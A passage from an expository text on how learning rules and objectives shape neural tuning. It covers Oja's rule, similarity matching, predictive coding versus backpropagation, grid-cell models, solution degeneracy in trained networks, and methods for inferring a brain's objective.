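Here xᵢ is the input at synapse i, wᵢ is its weight and η is the learning rate. The synapse needs only its own input, its own weight and the unit's output.

Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the weights start at 1 and 0, the average change is 0 for the first weight and 0.5η for the second, which grows because its input is positively correlated with the output. The weights stop changing when both reach 0.71. By then the variance of the output has risen from 1 to 1.5, the highest possible for weights whose squares add up to 1. This weighted sum is called the first principal component of the inputs. It is also the single number from which a linear readout can reconstruct both inputs with the smallest squared error, although no synapse receives a reconstruction error.

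If several units followed Oja's rule separately, they would all find the same component. They can find different components only if they influence one another. In Sanger's rule, from 1989, each unit learns from the part of the input that the preceding units have not accounted for, and the units find the principal components in order.

Cengiz Pehlevan, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with an objective for the whole population and deriving the synaptic rule from it. Their objective, similarity matching, is to minimise

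Σ (x·x′ − y·y′)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The product x·x′ measures how similar two input patterns are, and y·y′ measures how similar the population's responses to them are. This objective compares every input with every other, so it seems to require a memory of them all. But they showed that a network can pursue it with two sets of synapses. Connections from the inputs follow the average product of each input and each unit's activity. Inhibitory connections between units follow the average product of the two units' activities, so units that often respond together come to suppress each other. All of these changes depend only on activity at the two ends of the synapse.

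If there are fewer units than inputs, the population learns to represent the leading principal components, but individual units need not match individual components. The objective depends only on representational similarity, so rotating the responses leaves it unchanged, and networks with different starting weights can end up with different tuning curves. A local rule can therefore optimise a global objective that does not determine each unit's tuning. Requiring activity to be non-negative can remove much of this freedom, as in the efficient coding models.

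### Rules that follow no gradient

Although Oja's rule finds the unit with the most variable output, it is not strictly gradient descent or ascent on any quantity. If the updates to two weights follow the slope of the same function, a small increase in w₂ must affect the update to w₁ by the same amount as an equal small increase in w₁ affects the update to w₂. In the example above, with starting weights of 1 and 0, these effects are −0.5η and +0.5η, so the updates cannot follow the slope of any function of the weights.

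The average weight change under Oja's rule increases the ratio of the output's variance to the squared length of the weights, until it can rise no further. If the loss is defined as the negative of this ratio, the rule satisfies Bredenberg and Savin's inequality for reducing a loss, even though it does not follow the loss's gradient.

Other learning rules do not optimise any objective. Suppose that weight w₁ changes in proportion to −w₂, and w₂ changes in proportion to w₁. In very small steps, the weights move in a circle and return to where they started, so no function of the weights can have decreased at every step. Marblestone and colleagues proposed looking for this kind of circulation in real synapses. If it were strong, units might still have stable and interesting preferences for a while, but no objective would explain them.

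Physiologists have measured some learning rules directly, and theorists then have to look for an objective that these rules might optimise. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Whether a network of such synapses optimises anything depends on the rest of the circuit and on the input.

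### Backpropagation and predictive coding on a short chain

Predictive coding is both a theory of what neurons signal and a learning algorithm, an alternative to backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes the network it requires. Each unit that represents a value is paired with another that signals an error, the difference between the first unit's activity and the activity the network predicts for it.

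The smallest example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, all linear. The input and target are both 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5. The loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)².

Backpropagation first computes activities of 0.5 at the hidden unit and 0.25 at the output, which leaves an error of 0.75. It then changes the second weight in proportion to this error times the hidden activity, 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. It changes the first weight in proportion to the error times the second weight times the input, 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.375.

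Predictive coding holds the output at its target of 1 and lets the hidden activity h settle before any weight changes. The hidden unit's input predicts an activity of 0.5, and h in turn predicts an output of 0.5h. The activity settles where it minimises the total squared error,

½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − 0.5h)²

The minimum is at h = 0.8, where the error is 0.3 at the hidden unit and 0.6 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity at its start times the error at its end, which gives 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 for the first weight and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the second. These products are local in Whittington and Bogacz's sense. The target influences the first weight's change because it has already changed the hidden unit's activity.

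The changes of 0.30 and 0.48 don't follow the slope of the original loss, but they do follow the slope of another one. If we substitute the settled value of h into the total squared error, we get

½(1 − w₁w₂)² / (1 + w₂²)

This is zero exactly when the original loss is zero, so both methods have the same perfect solutions but take different paths to them.

When the output is already correct, neither predictive coding nor backpropagation changes anything, so the two methods trivially coincide. Whittington and Bogacz proved that predictive coding also approaches backpropagation for certain parameters. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation (2023)* explains that this happens when the assumed variance at the output is very large, so that the output error has little influence on the hidden activity, and the learning rate is rescaled to compensate. With a variance of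 100 in the chain, the hidden activity settles at 0.504, and the rescaled changes are 0.374 and 0.377.

Later proofs show that modified versions of predictive coding match backpropagation exactly. Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, reviews the "fixed prediction assumption", which freezes each prediction at its value from the initial forward pass. The hidden error in the chain then settles at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, as in backpropagation. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) notes that freezing is unnecessary if the weights change early enough, because the first update of the activities already produces errors equal to backpropagation's gradients. *Predictive Coding* (2022) describes a variant called Z-IL, which does this by changing each layer's weights when an error first reaches that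 layer.

These proofs support biological realism less than they seem to. Rosenbaum points out that predictive coding with fixed predictions is algorithmically equivalent to implementing backpropagation directly, so it is unclear why it should be more plausible in a brain. Without fixed predictions, predictive coding learned to read handwritten digits about as well as backpropagation, although its weight changes differed from the true gradients, especially in the first two layers. It failed to converge on a larger network for colour photographs. Rosenbaum also found that large prediction errors inside such networks need not correspond to surprising features of the input. Error units that serve learning might therefore not resemble the surprise-driven neurons that physiologists look for.

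Approximating backpropagation may also be the wrong standard. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* treats the settling of activity as a learning principle in its own right. The network first settles into the activity it should have, then changes its weights to match.

### Which solution the rule finds

To see what the choice of rule does to tuning, we can let the chain train until its output is correct. A third rule, feedback alignment, makes the contrast clearer. It replaces the second weight with a fixed random number when it sends the error back to the first weight, which spares the brain from having to keep matching weights in both directions. With very small steps, the weights end at these values:

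| Learning rule | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictive coding | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback of 1 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback of −1 | −1.58 | −0.63 |

All four chains started from the same weights, with the same input and target, and all output exactly 1. The hidden unit's response to the input equals the first weight, so its tuning differs from chain to chain. In the last chain, the response has the opposite sign. The loss in that chain rises at first because the feedback pushes the first weight the wrong way, and it falls only as the second weight adapts to the feedback.

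The learning rule matters here because every pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task perfectly. A small penalty on squared weights would nearly remove the difference between backpropagation and predictive coding, since equal weights would then be the solution with the smallest penalty. Whether a learning rule affects tuning therefore depends on how much freedom the objective and constraints leave the weights.

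### Objectives for layers and single neurons

Local objectives avoid sending an error through many layers, but layers trained this way may not produce useful features together. In 2019 Sindy Löwe, Peter O'Connor and Bastiaan Veeling tested this with Greedy InfoMax, which divides a network into modules and passes no error between them. Each module learned to describe part of an image or sound well enough to tell a real neighbouring or later part from false ones. The resulting features worked about as well for classifying images as those from a network trained as a whole on the same kind of objective.

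Manu Halvagal and Friedemann Zenke (2023) proposed a learning rule closer to how real synapses change. One part reduces moment-to-moment changes in a unit's activity, which favours features that last, such as the identity of an object as it moves. A unit could meet this goal by never changing its activity, so a second, Hebbian part pushes the activity to vary. A third part reduces duplication between units. Deep networks that used this rule in every layer learned to represent objects without labelled training data. The rule also reproduced changes that experimenters had observed in monkeys' IT neurons after altering what the animals saw.

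These networks weaken the inference that a system with object-selective units was optimised to recognise objects. If each layer is optimised for its own predictive goal, units can become selective for objects, and the rest of the brain can use them for recognition, even though recognition did not shape them during learning. Natural selection might still have favoured these local goals because they helped with recognition, in which case evolution, but not synaptic learning, would have optimised the brain for recognition.

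A single neuron can also have its own objective. In 2024 Jason Moore, Chklovskii and colleagues proposed that a neuron acts as a feedback controller, using its output to steer its surroundings towards a particular state. Those surroundings include other neurons and, through the body, the outside world. The neuron's output affects them, and its later inputs reflect those effects. The theory accounts for several features of real neurons, including the timing dependence of their plasticity. Unlike theories in which a neuron only predicts its input, it gives the neuron an objective that covers the consequences of its output. Policy gradient differs from ordinary training on the ferry forecasts in the same way.

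If this theory were right, a neuron's tuning might depend on what it can influence as well as what it can detect. Two neurons with identical inputs could develop different tuning because their outputs went to different places.

### Changing the rule in vision networks

The direct way to test whether a learning rule affects tuning is to change only the rule. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan did this in a model of area 7a and found that reinforcement learning produced units much like those from backpropagation. A recent series of studies tried the same for the visual cortex, and its results have changed several times.

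In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a small convolutional network five times with each of four learning rules (backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity). The networks learned to sort 8,000 small photographs into ten categories. Leutenegger then measured their representational similarity to fMRI responses from three people who had viewed 720 pictures of objects. After one pass through the training images, the networks trained with backpropagation seemed to have lost 90% of the untrained network's similarity to V1, compared with 25% for predictive coding and 31% for the spike-timing rule. Leutenegger concluded that local rules preserve brain-like structure better than backpropagation does.

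Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion in August. A programming error had made the predictive coding and spike-timing networks readjust their activity to each batch of test images, which hid the very drift that the study set out to measure. With the error repaired, predictive coding lost more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did:

| Learning rule | Change in V1 similarity before the repair | After the repair |
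|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| Predictive coding | +0.001 | −0.040 |
| Spike-timing rule | +0.004 | −0.018 |

Even the repaired figures are weak evidence about the learning rules. Training with predictive coding moved the first layer's weights by only about 2% of their initial size, probably too little to explain such a large change in the layer's similarity to V1. The change may come from the running averages that the network uses to normalise its activity. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, also found that backpropagation's loss of similarity vanished when the test images were 32 pixels wide, like the training images, instead of 224. Predictive coding still lost 0.025 and feedback alignment 0.021.

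In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced much of the remaining disagreement to how the analysis treats average responses. In the original analysis, an untrained network beat backpropagation at V1 by 0.030. Standardising each unit's responses put backpropagation ahead by 0.011. Backpropagation also beat the untrained network and the other three rules when regression linked the first layer to V1. These results weaken Leutenegger's earlier evidence that V1 needs no training.

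However, a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks did. At the finest spatial detail, its median correlation with the responses was 0.111, compared with 0.088 for backpropagation. The comparison therefore can't show much about which learning rule V1 uses.

Training had a steadier effect in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) found that networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding or the spike-timing rule all aligned better with LOC than the untrained network did, and that no two trained networks differed significantly. This is only weak evidence that the objective matters in LOC and the learning rule does not, because the networks differed greatly in how well they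 had learned the task. Accuracy was 75% for backpropagation, 57% for both predictive coding and the spike-timing rule, and 39% for feedback alignment. Backpropagation also trained the final layers of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks, and in this implementation predictive coding never changed the third layer, which Leutenegger compared with LOC.

Representational similarity would also miss the difference if two rules produced rotated versions of the same population.

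### Grid cells with a local rule

Grid cells allow a clearer comparison because researchers can look at each unit's firing map. In *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024) kept the task and centre-surround place-cell targets that had produced grids before, but replaced backpropagation with predictive coding. Their recurrent network had 2,048 hidden units, and the simulated box was 1.4 metres square. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design with backpropagation through time, which sends errors back through all the earlier moments of a journey.

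Both networks learned to path-integrate and formed triangular lattices. Their grid scores were similar when the simulated animal moved slowly. When it moved faster, the predictive coding network preserved its lattices better, although it tracked position slightly less accurately.

The results are so alike partly because predictive coding's update to a recurrent weight has nearly the same form as the update in a version of backpropagation that carries errors back only one time step. But predictive coding uses the previous hidden activity after that moment's error has corrected it, so some information about past errors carries forward. Predictive coding performed the same as one-step backpropagation with a single round of settling, and improved with more rounds, up to about 20. One-step backpropagation also formed lattices, though with lower grid scores, so units don't need errors from the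 distant past to become grid-like.

Other changes had much larger effects than the change of rule:

- With plain Gaussian place cells as the target, the network tracked position just as well but formed no triangular lattices.
- With negative activity allowed, it formed irregular patterns.
- Without velocity input, it tracked position worse than a model that assumed the animal never moved, yet its grid scores were similar to those of the original.

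This supports the view that these grids come mainly from the readout target and the ban on negative activity, not from path integration.

Tang and colleagues also trained a simpler network that had no movement to track and only had to reconstruct place-cell activity. It formed lattices only when its activity was constrained to be both sparse and non-negative. These lattices all had about the same period, whereas principal component analysis of the same place cells, with negative values forbidden, produces lattices of several periods. Tang and colleagues suspect that their network lacks this range because, unlike principal component analysis, it doesn't order its units by how much of the variation in the input they explain. Patterns that explain more of the variation have larger periods.

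In the two-weight chain, the task did not determine the hidden unit's response, so the response depended on the learning rule. In the grid networks, the target and the constraints strongly favour one kind of pattern, so quite different rules produce it. But the comparison covers only a few rules, all of which reduce errors in reproducing place-cell activity. A rule with a different objective could produce a different pattern.

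### The signals that reach a unit

A global objective can shape a unit's tuning only through error signals that reach the unit during life, or through selection, which acts more slowly on the genes that govern wiring and plasticity. If neither route linked object recognition to V1, V1 could still be essential for recognising objects, but recognition would have played no part in its tuning.

A teaching signal may also not be specific enough to explain why neighbouring units differ. The simplest such signal is a single quantity, such as a burst of dopamine, that reaches many neurons at once. It can guide learning if neurons vary their activity at random and strengthen whatever activity came before success. Whittington and Bogacz note that this kind of learning can be slow and scales poorly with network size. Backpropagation instead gives each unit its own signal, whose sign and size depend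 on the unit's effect on the output. Neuroscientists long doubted that the cortex could do anything similar.

Such signals are hard to look for because researchers usually don't know how a particular neuron affects an animal's success. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing the effects themselves. They used the activity of two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. The groups were intermingled and equally active on the first day. As the six mice learned the task, the helpful neurons stayed about as active as before, while the harmful ones became less active.

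A broadcast reward could eventually produce the same change in activity, so the change alone would not show that each neuron received its own signal. Francioni and colleagues therefore also recorded from the neurons' apical dendrites, long branches that receive much of the feedback from other areas. They measured whether the signal in the dendrite was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. In helpful neurons, it was larger than predicted while the pattern approached the target and smaller while the pattern moved away. In harmful neurons the relationship was reversed, and this contrast appeared in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

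In further experiments, the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that suppress these dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the animals learned poorly. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where the team works, *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and the team considers it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

This experiment comes close to changing the objective in a living brain. The researchers decided what each neuron's activity would do for the animal, and neurons that had started out equally active then diverged in their levels of activity. They measured overall activity rather than tuning curves, so we don't know whether such signals also determine which stimuli a neuron prefers.

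The evidence that the signals guide learning is also incomplete. Activating the inhibitory neurons reduced the recorded neurons' overall activity, which might have disrupted learning in some other way. The dendritic signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from, and whether they change synapses or only help control the neurons' activity from moment to moment.

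## Inferring a brain's objective from its tuning

Researchers who train a network choose its loss and then see what tuning develops, but neuroscientists who study an animal have to infer the objective from the tuning they measure. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes the most ambitious version of this inverse problem, which is to find the target functions, constraints and learning rules that would together produce every feature measured in a circuit.

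Different objectives can have the same best solution, as L₁ and L₂ did in the earlier example, so a match between a model and a brain doesn't establish the brain's objective. One objective can also have many solutions, which is called degeneracy. A network trained on the right objective may therefore be tuned quite differently from the brain, so a mismatch doesn't rule the objective out.

### Inferring a loss from a response curve

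The inference is easiest when the objective is the only unknown. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) divide the theory of an efficient code into four parts: how often each stimulus occurs, how stimuli become noisy responses, a limit on resources, and a loss that scores the uncertainty left after each response. If we know the first three parts, we can compare the codes that are optimal under different losses.

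In the simplest example, a stimulus consists of two quantities, and any of three encoders can represent it. Each encoder leaves a different amount of uncertainty about each quantity, measured as a standard deviation.

| Remaining uncertainty | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | 9 | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

Maximising information means minimising the product, which favours the top encoder even though it discards the second quantity. Minimising the average absolute error favours the middle encoder, and minimising the average squared error favours the bottom one. If an animal had the bottom encoder and these three encoders were its only options, we could reject the other two losses.

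Park and Pillow also reanalysed Laughlin's recordings from the blowfly, the classic evidence that a neuron maximises information. They found that minimising the average square root of the error explains the measured curve better than maximising information does. Under this loss, an error four times as large counts only twice as much.

The rival curves are fairly similar. With weak, constant noise, minimising the average of |error|^q makes the slope proportional to p(s)^(1/(1+q)), where p(s) is again how common stimulus s is. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed stimuli, the square-root loss puts the half-response at 1.04, compared with 0.69 for the information objective. But noise that grows with the response can move the information objective's half-response even further, to 1.23. A wrong assumption about noise could therefore lead us to infer the wrong loss, even for a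 single neuron with a one-dimensional stimulus.

### Many solutions to one task

Memory and decision tasks constrain a network's activity far less. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's internal activity such tasks determine. In one task, three channels delivered occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. The researchers trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty from 30 random starting points. All 2,880 resulting networks per task had low error.

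They first tested how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks, and found that this depended heavily on architecture and activation function. In a task that required adding up noisy evidence, some untrained networks resembled a trained network more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

The researchers then compared the networks' fixed points, which are states where activity stays constant as long as the input does. In the pulse task, networks typically had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, and unstable points that routed activity between them. This arrangement was much the same in all the architectures. In the evidence task, the arrangement still varied somewhat with the activation function.

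A task can determine how a network moves from one state to another without determining the activity patterns that make up those states. The tuning of single units may vary even more, because the alignment test is unaffected by rotations of the population's activity.

Even the shared fixed points may result partly from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if its activity was linearly predictable from that of the earlier ones. The later networks solved standard tasks by holding information in activity patterns that kept changing, rather than relying on stable fixed points. Some did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside their training. Ordinary training therefore gives a biased sample of the possible solutions, and evolution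 may have found others.

Ordinary training doesn't always lead to the same type of solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss.

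### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

According to the contravariance principle, networks trained on harder tasks should be more alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), using 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: path integration, generating sine waves, remembering pulses, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They made the tasks harder mainly by adding inputs and outputs. In the comparison task, they also lengthened the delay or required a second kind of answer. For each version, they trained 50 networks from different random initial weights until their errors were similarly low.

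They compared two networks' weights by reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible and measuring the remaining difference. They compared dynamics by fitting each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its recent activity, then measuring the difference between the rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

As the tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike but their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues think the weights diverged partly because harder tasks pushed them further from their random starting values. A comparison of representations, which ignored how activity changed over time, showed no consistent trend. The experiment supports the principle for dynamics but not for weights or representations. It also provides little evidence about tuning, since two networks could have identical dynamics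 by this measure and quite different tuning curves.

More surprisingly, Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more like one another in weights, dynamics and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Cao and Yamins had expected spare capacity to allow more varied solutions. Huang and colleagues controlled for how much training changed the networks' internal features, because large networks can otherwise rely on the random features they start with. Penalties that favoured sparse or simply structured weights also made networks more alike at all three levels. Training seems to reach a narrower range of solutions in larger networks, even though more solutions may well be possible.

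Spare capacity can also be hard to detect by examining units. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to imitate another network of known size. Until a network reached that size, each added unit contributed about 10.8 directions in parameter space that were needed to recover the network's performance. Beyond that size, each unit still added 21 parameters but only about 1.7 such directions. Deleting individual weights or units failed to reveal much of this redundancy, because it was spread across combinations of parameters. An experimenter who silences neurons one at a time could likewise underestimate how many other solutions the brain might have used.

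### How costs narrow the choice

Unconstrained linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by working out every optimal solution for a network with one hidden layer. They also altered the hidden activity of a nonlinear network trained to read digits until its responses to 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

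Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the input does not. In the two-weight chain from the previous section, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same correct output as weights of 4 and 0.25. Noise in the input affects both chains equally because their total gain is the same. But if each weight fluctuates with a variance of 0.01, the average squared error is 0.020 for the first chain and 0.161 for the second.

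In larger linear networks, robustness to weight noise leaves only one optimal pattern of representational similarity. Real synapses fluctuate too, so a similar pressure could make brains and networks more alike. But it doesn't fix the tuning of single units, because rotating the population's responses can change each unit's tuning without changing the similarity pattern.

Braun and colleagues also show that similar activity is weak evidence of a shared function. When they used regression to predict one network's hidden units from another's, the prediction score depended more on the kind of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function. Networks that also represented irrelevant features of the input predicted others well, even when their functions differed.

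Different penalties can even favour opposite mechanisms. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed linear networks that must store a number and report it after a delay τ. With a penalty on weights, the best network holds the number in one pattern of activity that persists through the delay. With a penalty on activity, the best networks resemble a chain of patterns that amplifies a faint signal just in time for the report. For a stored value of 1, a single, steadily decaying pattern needs a total squared activity of at least about 2.7τ. A chain of 100 units can reduce this to about 0.03τ, but it needs much larger weights and is more sensitive to noise.

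Two animals' brains could be optimised for the same task but show different activity, persistent in one and a brief sequence in the other, because the relative penalties on activity and connections differ. An experimenter who saw this difference might wrongly conclude that the brains had different objectives.

### Testing the methods on known systems

Researchers can test their inference methods on systems they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of a chip used in early home computers, treating three video games as its behaviours. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its transistors to its overall design.

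The methods produced results similar to those published in neuroscience journals. Disabling some transistors stopped one game but not the other two, although those transistors performed basic operations that were not specific to that game. Some transistors had tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, even though representing brightness was not the function of any transistor. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

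A designed chip may be an unfair test for methods meant for brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using trained networks instead, because they share more features with brains and researchers can record and alter every unit. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance what procedure a trained network has learned, since an analyst who knows the answer may be guided by it. For Lindsay, an analysis succeeds if it suggests a hypothesis about the network that a new experiment confirms. Trained networks also suit the inverse problem because we know their loss.

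Luo, Mok and Love found units that responded like place cells in both trained and untrained object-recognition networks. Other units responded like cells that fire near walls or cells that signal which way an animal is facing. A neuroscientist judging by tuning alone might easily conclude, wrongly, that the networks had been optimised for navigation.

Luo, Mok and Love then removed the units with the clearest spatial tuning and could still decode position from the rest. Spatial tuning was therefore neither evidence of a spatial objective nor necessary for the units to carry spatial information. An animal may still rely on its place cells, because a decoder fitted by researchers can use information that other parts of the brain never use. To find out whether it does, experimenters would have to silence those cells and observe the animal's behaviour.

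### Statistical methods for the inference

In 2021 Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues proposed a Bayesian test of whether a neural system is close to the optimum for a given objective. They describe the system by its parameters θ, such as the shape of a receptive field, and assume that

probability of θ ∝ exp(β × U(θ))

where U(θ) measures how well those parameters meet the objective. If β is zero, the objective has no influence and all parameters are equally probable. If β is large, only parameters near the optimum are probable. The researchers then calculate which values of β best explain the data.

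Suppose a neuron has three possible settings, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 2, their probabilities are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. Compared with a β of zero, this makes the best setting 2.6 times as probable for one neuron, and about 120 times as probable for five independent neurons all at once.

The result also depends on which alternative settings are included. A neuron at the middle setting counts against a β of 2, because it would be more likely, at 33%, if β were zero. But if we add 97 useless settings with a score of 0, its probability is 4.6% with β at 2 and only 1% with β at zero, so the same neuron now counts in favour of optimisation. Researchers therefore need to use a realistic set of alternatives. They also need to test rival objectives, since any objective that gives the same scores would pass the test equally well.

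Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, try to recover the objective without guessing it first. They adapt inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent finds rewarding from how it acts. In their version, each neuron's firing is chosen to bring the network into rewarded states, with a penalty for making that firing depend on the neuron's inputs.

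They tested the method on a simulated network of eight neurons that earned a reward for firing exactly two spikes in response to one input and six in response to another. This goal was hard to guess from the tuning curves, but the method recovered it from the network's activity. They then used the inferred reward to predict how the tuning curves would change if one input became rarer or a neuron died.

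The method works because it assumes the form of the cost. It also assumes that the neurons are optimised, so it would find a reward function even for a network that wasn't optimised for anything. Predictions about altered inputs or missing neurons are therefore the more important test. Chalk and colleagues made these predictions only for simulated networks.

How a system changes during learning provides further evidence, because systems with the same final tuning may have reached it in different ways. In 2020 Nayebi, Sanjana Srivastava and colleagues trained many artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, while varying the architecture, loss and other settings. They recorded summary statistics of weights and activity during training, then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from them. The classifier worked well, even on architectures it hadn't been trained on.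 Statistics of activity were more reliable than statistics of weights when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units.

Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings of several hundred neurons at intervals during learning could be enough to identify a learning rule. However, their classifier can output only one of the four rules in its training data, even if the brain uses a different one. Identifying the rule would also only narrow the search for the objective, since the same rule can reduce many different losses.

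### Whether single-unit tuning is diagnostic

Whittington and Dorrell defend using single-neuron tuning to work out what a brain is doing. They argue that a few biological constraints, especially non-negative firing and limited energy, restrict both the algorithms a network can use and the tuning of its units, so the tuning can reveal the algorithm. They point out that place cells and grid cells look very similar when researchers reduce each population's activity to a few dimensions, although the single cells are clearly different.

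Their main example is a network that must classify four points. In two dimensions, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the classes. A third dimension separates them by a distance Δ. If Δ is large, the network needs only two hidden units, which respond to the third dimension. If Δ is small, it uses four, one for each point. An experimenter could tell which method the network was using from the units' responses.

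In this example, the network has to classify the points correctly whatever Δ is, so the difference in tuning reveals the algorithm and something about the data, but not the objective. The researchers who devised the task attributed the difference to how quickly the network learns each solution, but Whittington and Dorrell show that penalising energy use would produce the same result. They also concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly in vision, where researchers often don't know the task.

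Many neuroscientists now regard the population, rather than the single neuron, as the basic unit of computation. Lindsay notes that several studies of artificial networks have found that sharply tuned units matter less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong selectivity can accompany worse performance. Luo, Mok and Love draw a similar conclusion from their spatial units.

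Population-level analysis has a similar problem because it often concentrates on the patterns that account for most of the variation in activity. In the activity-efficient networks that Qian and Pehlevan studied, the largest patterns were not the ones with the most influence on the output. Experiments on a motor area of the mouse cortex have also found small patterns of activity with large effects on behaviour. The analysis could therefore miss the activity that matters most for the task.

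Whether to use single neurons or populations to infer the objective depends partly on whether the constraints allow only one best set of tuning curves. If many rotations of the population's responses are equally good, a single neuron's tuning is partly accidental, and only properties that rotation leaves unchanged can be informative about the objective.

### Describing how the brain learns

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested giving up on a compact description of the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about the visual world. They argued that brains may likewise be much easier to understand through their rules for learning and development than through their tuning curves or connections. Richards and colleagues similarly proposed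 describing brains by their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

This is a good reason to look for objectives, but they are still hard to find. The programmer can read the code, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer it, often from the same tuning curves that Lillicrap and Kording consider uninformative. Their argument therefore supports experiments that observe or alter learning, like those Nayebi and colleagues simulated. Lindsay thinks simpler descriptions of trained networks are still worth seeking, since some description should be shorter than a complete list of weights and activities.

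### What a sound inference needs

Suppose we want to know which loss a contrast-sensitive neuron minimises. Its range of possible contrasts has a lower and an upper half. In the animal's usual surroundings, 80% of contrasts fall in the lower half and 20% in the upper half, spread evenly within each. We need rival objectives, because one good fit doesn't show that others would fit worse. We also need to give them matched constraints, in this case the same response range and the same measured noise. With weak, constant noise, the three losses from the blowfly example predict how much of the neuron's response range it should devote to the lower half:

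| Objective | Usual surroundings | Frequencies reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise information | 80% | 20% |
| Minimise square-root error | 72% | 28% |
| Minimise squared error | 61% | 39% |

A theorist who already knows the neuron's curve could adjust the noise or the loss until the model fits. Publishing predictions in advance, such as those in the right-hand column, makes this much harder. An experimenter could then raise animals in surroundings where strong contrasts are common and see whether the curve moves to one of the predicted values. If it does, that would be good evidence for one loss over the other two. If the curve doesn't move at all, evolution may have shaped the neuron, and it may be unable to adapt within one lifetime.

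Changing an animal's surroundings changes the data but not the objective. A more direct intervention is to change what counts as success, as Francioni and colleagues did when they chose which neurons' activity would be rewarded in a mouse. This is possible only if the objective acts through signals during the animal's life. If it acted through past selection, researchers could instead predict the tuning of related species that live in different surroundings, before anyone has recorded from them.

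## What a trained model's known objective says about its units

Developers know a trained network's objective, so we can ask how much of its internal activity could be predicted from that objective before measuring any units. Language models are a good test case. They first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or another symbol. The loss is cross-entropy, as in image classifiers, with tokens in place of categories, so it falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. The loss has no term for what any unit should respond to, so predicting the units' responses also requires information about the data, the architecture or the training method.

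### Deriving a geometry in advance

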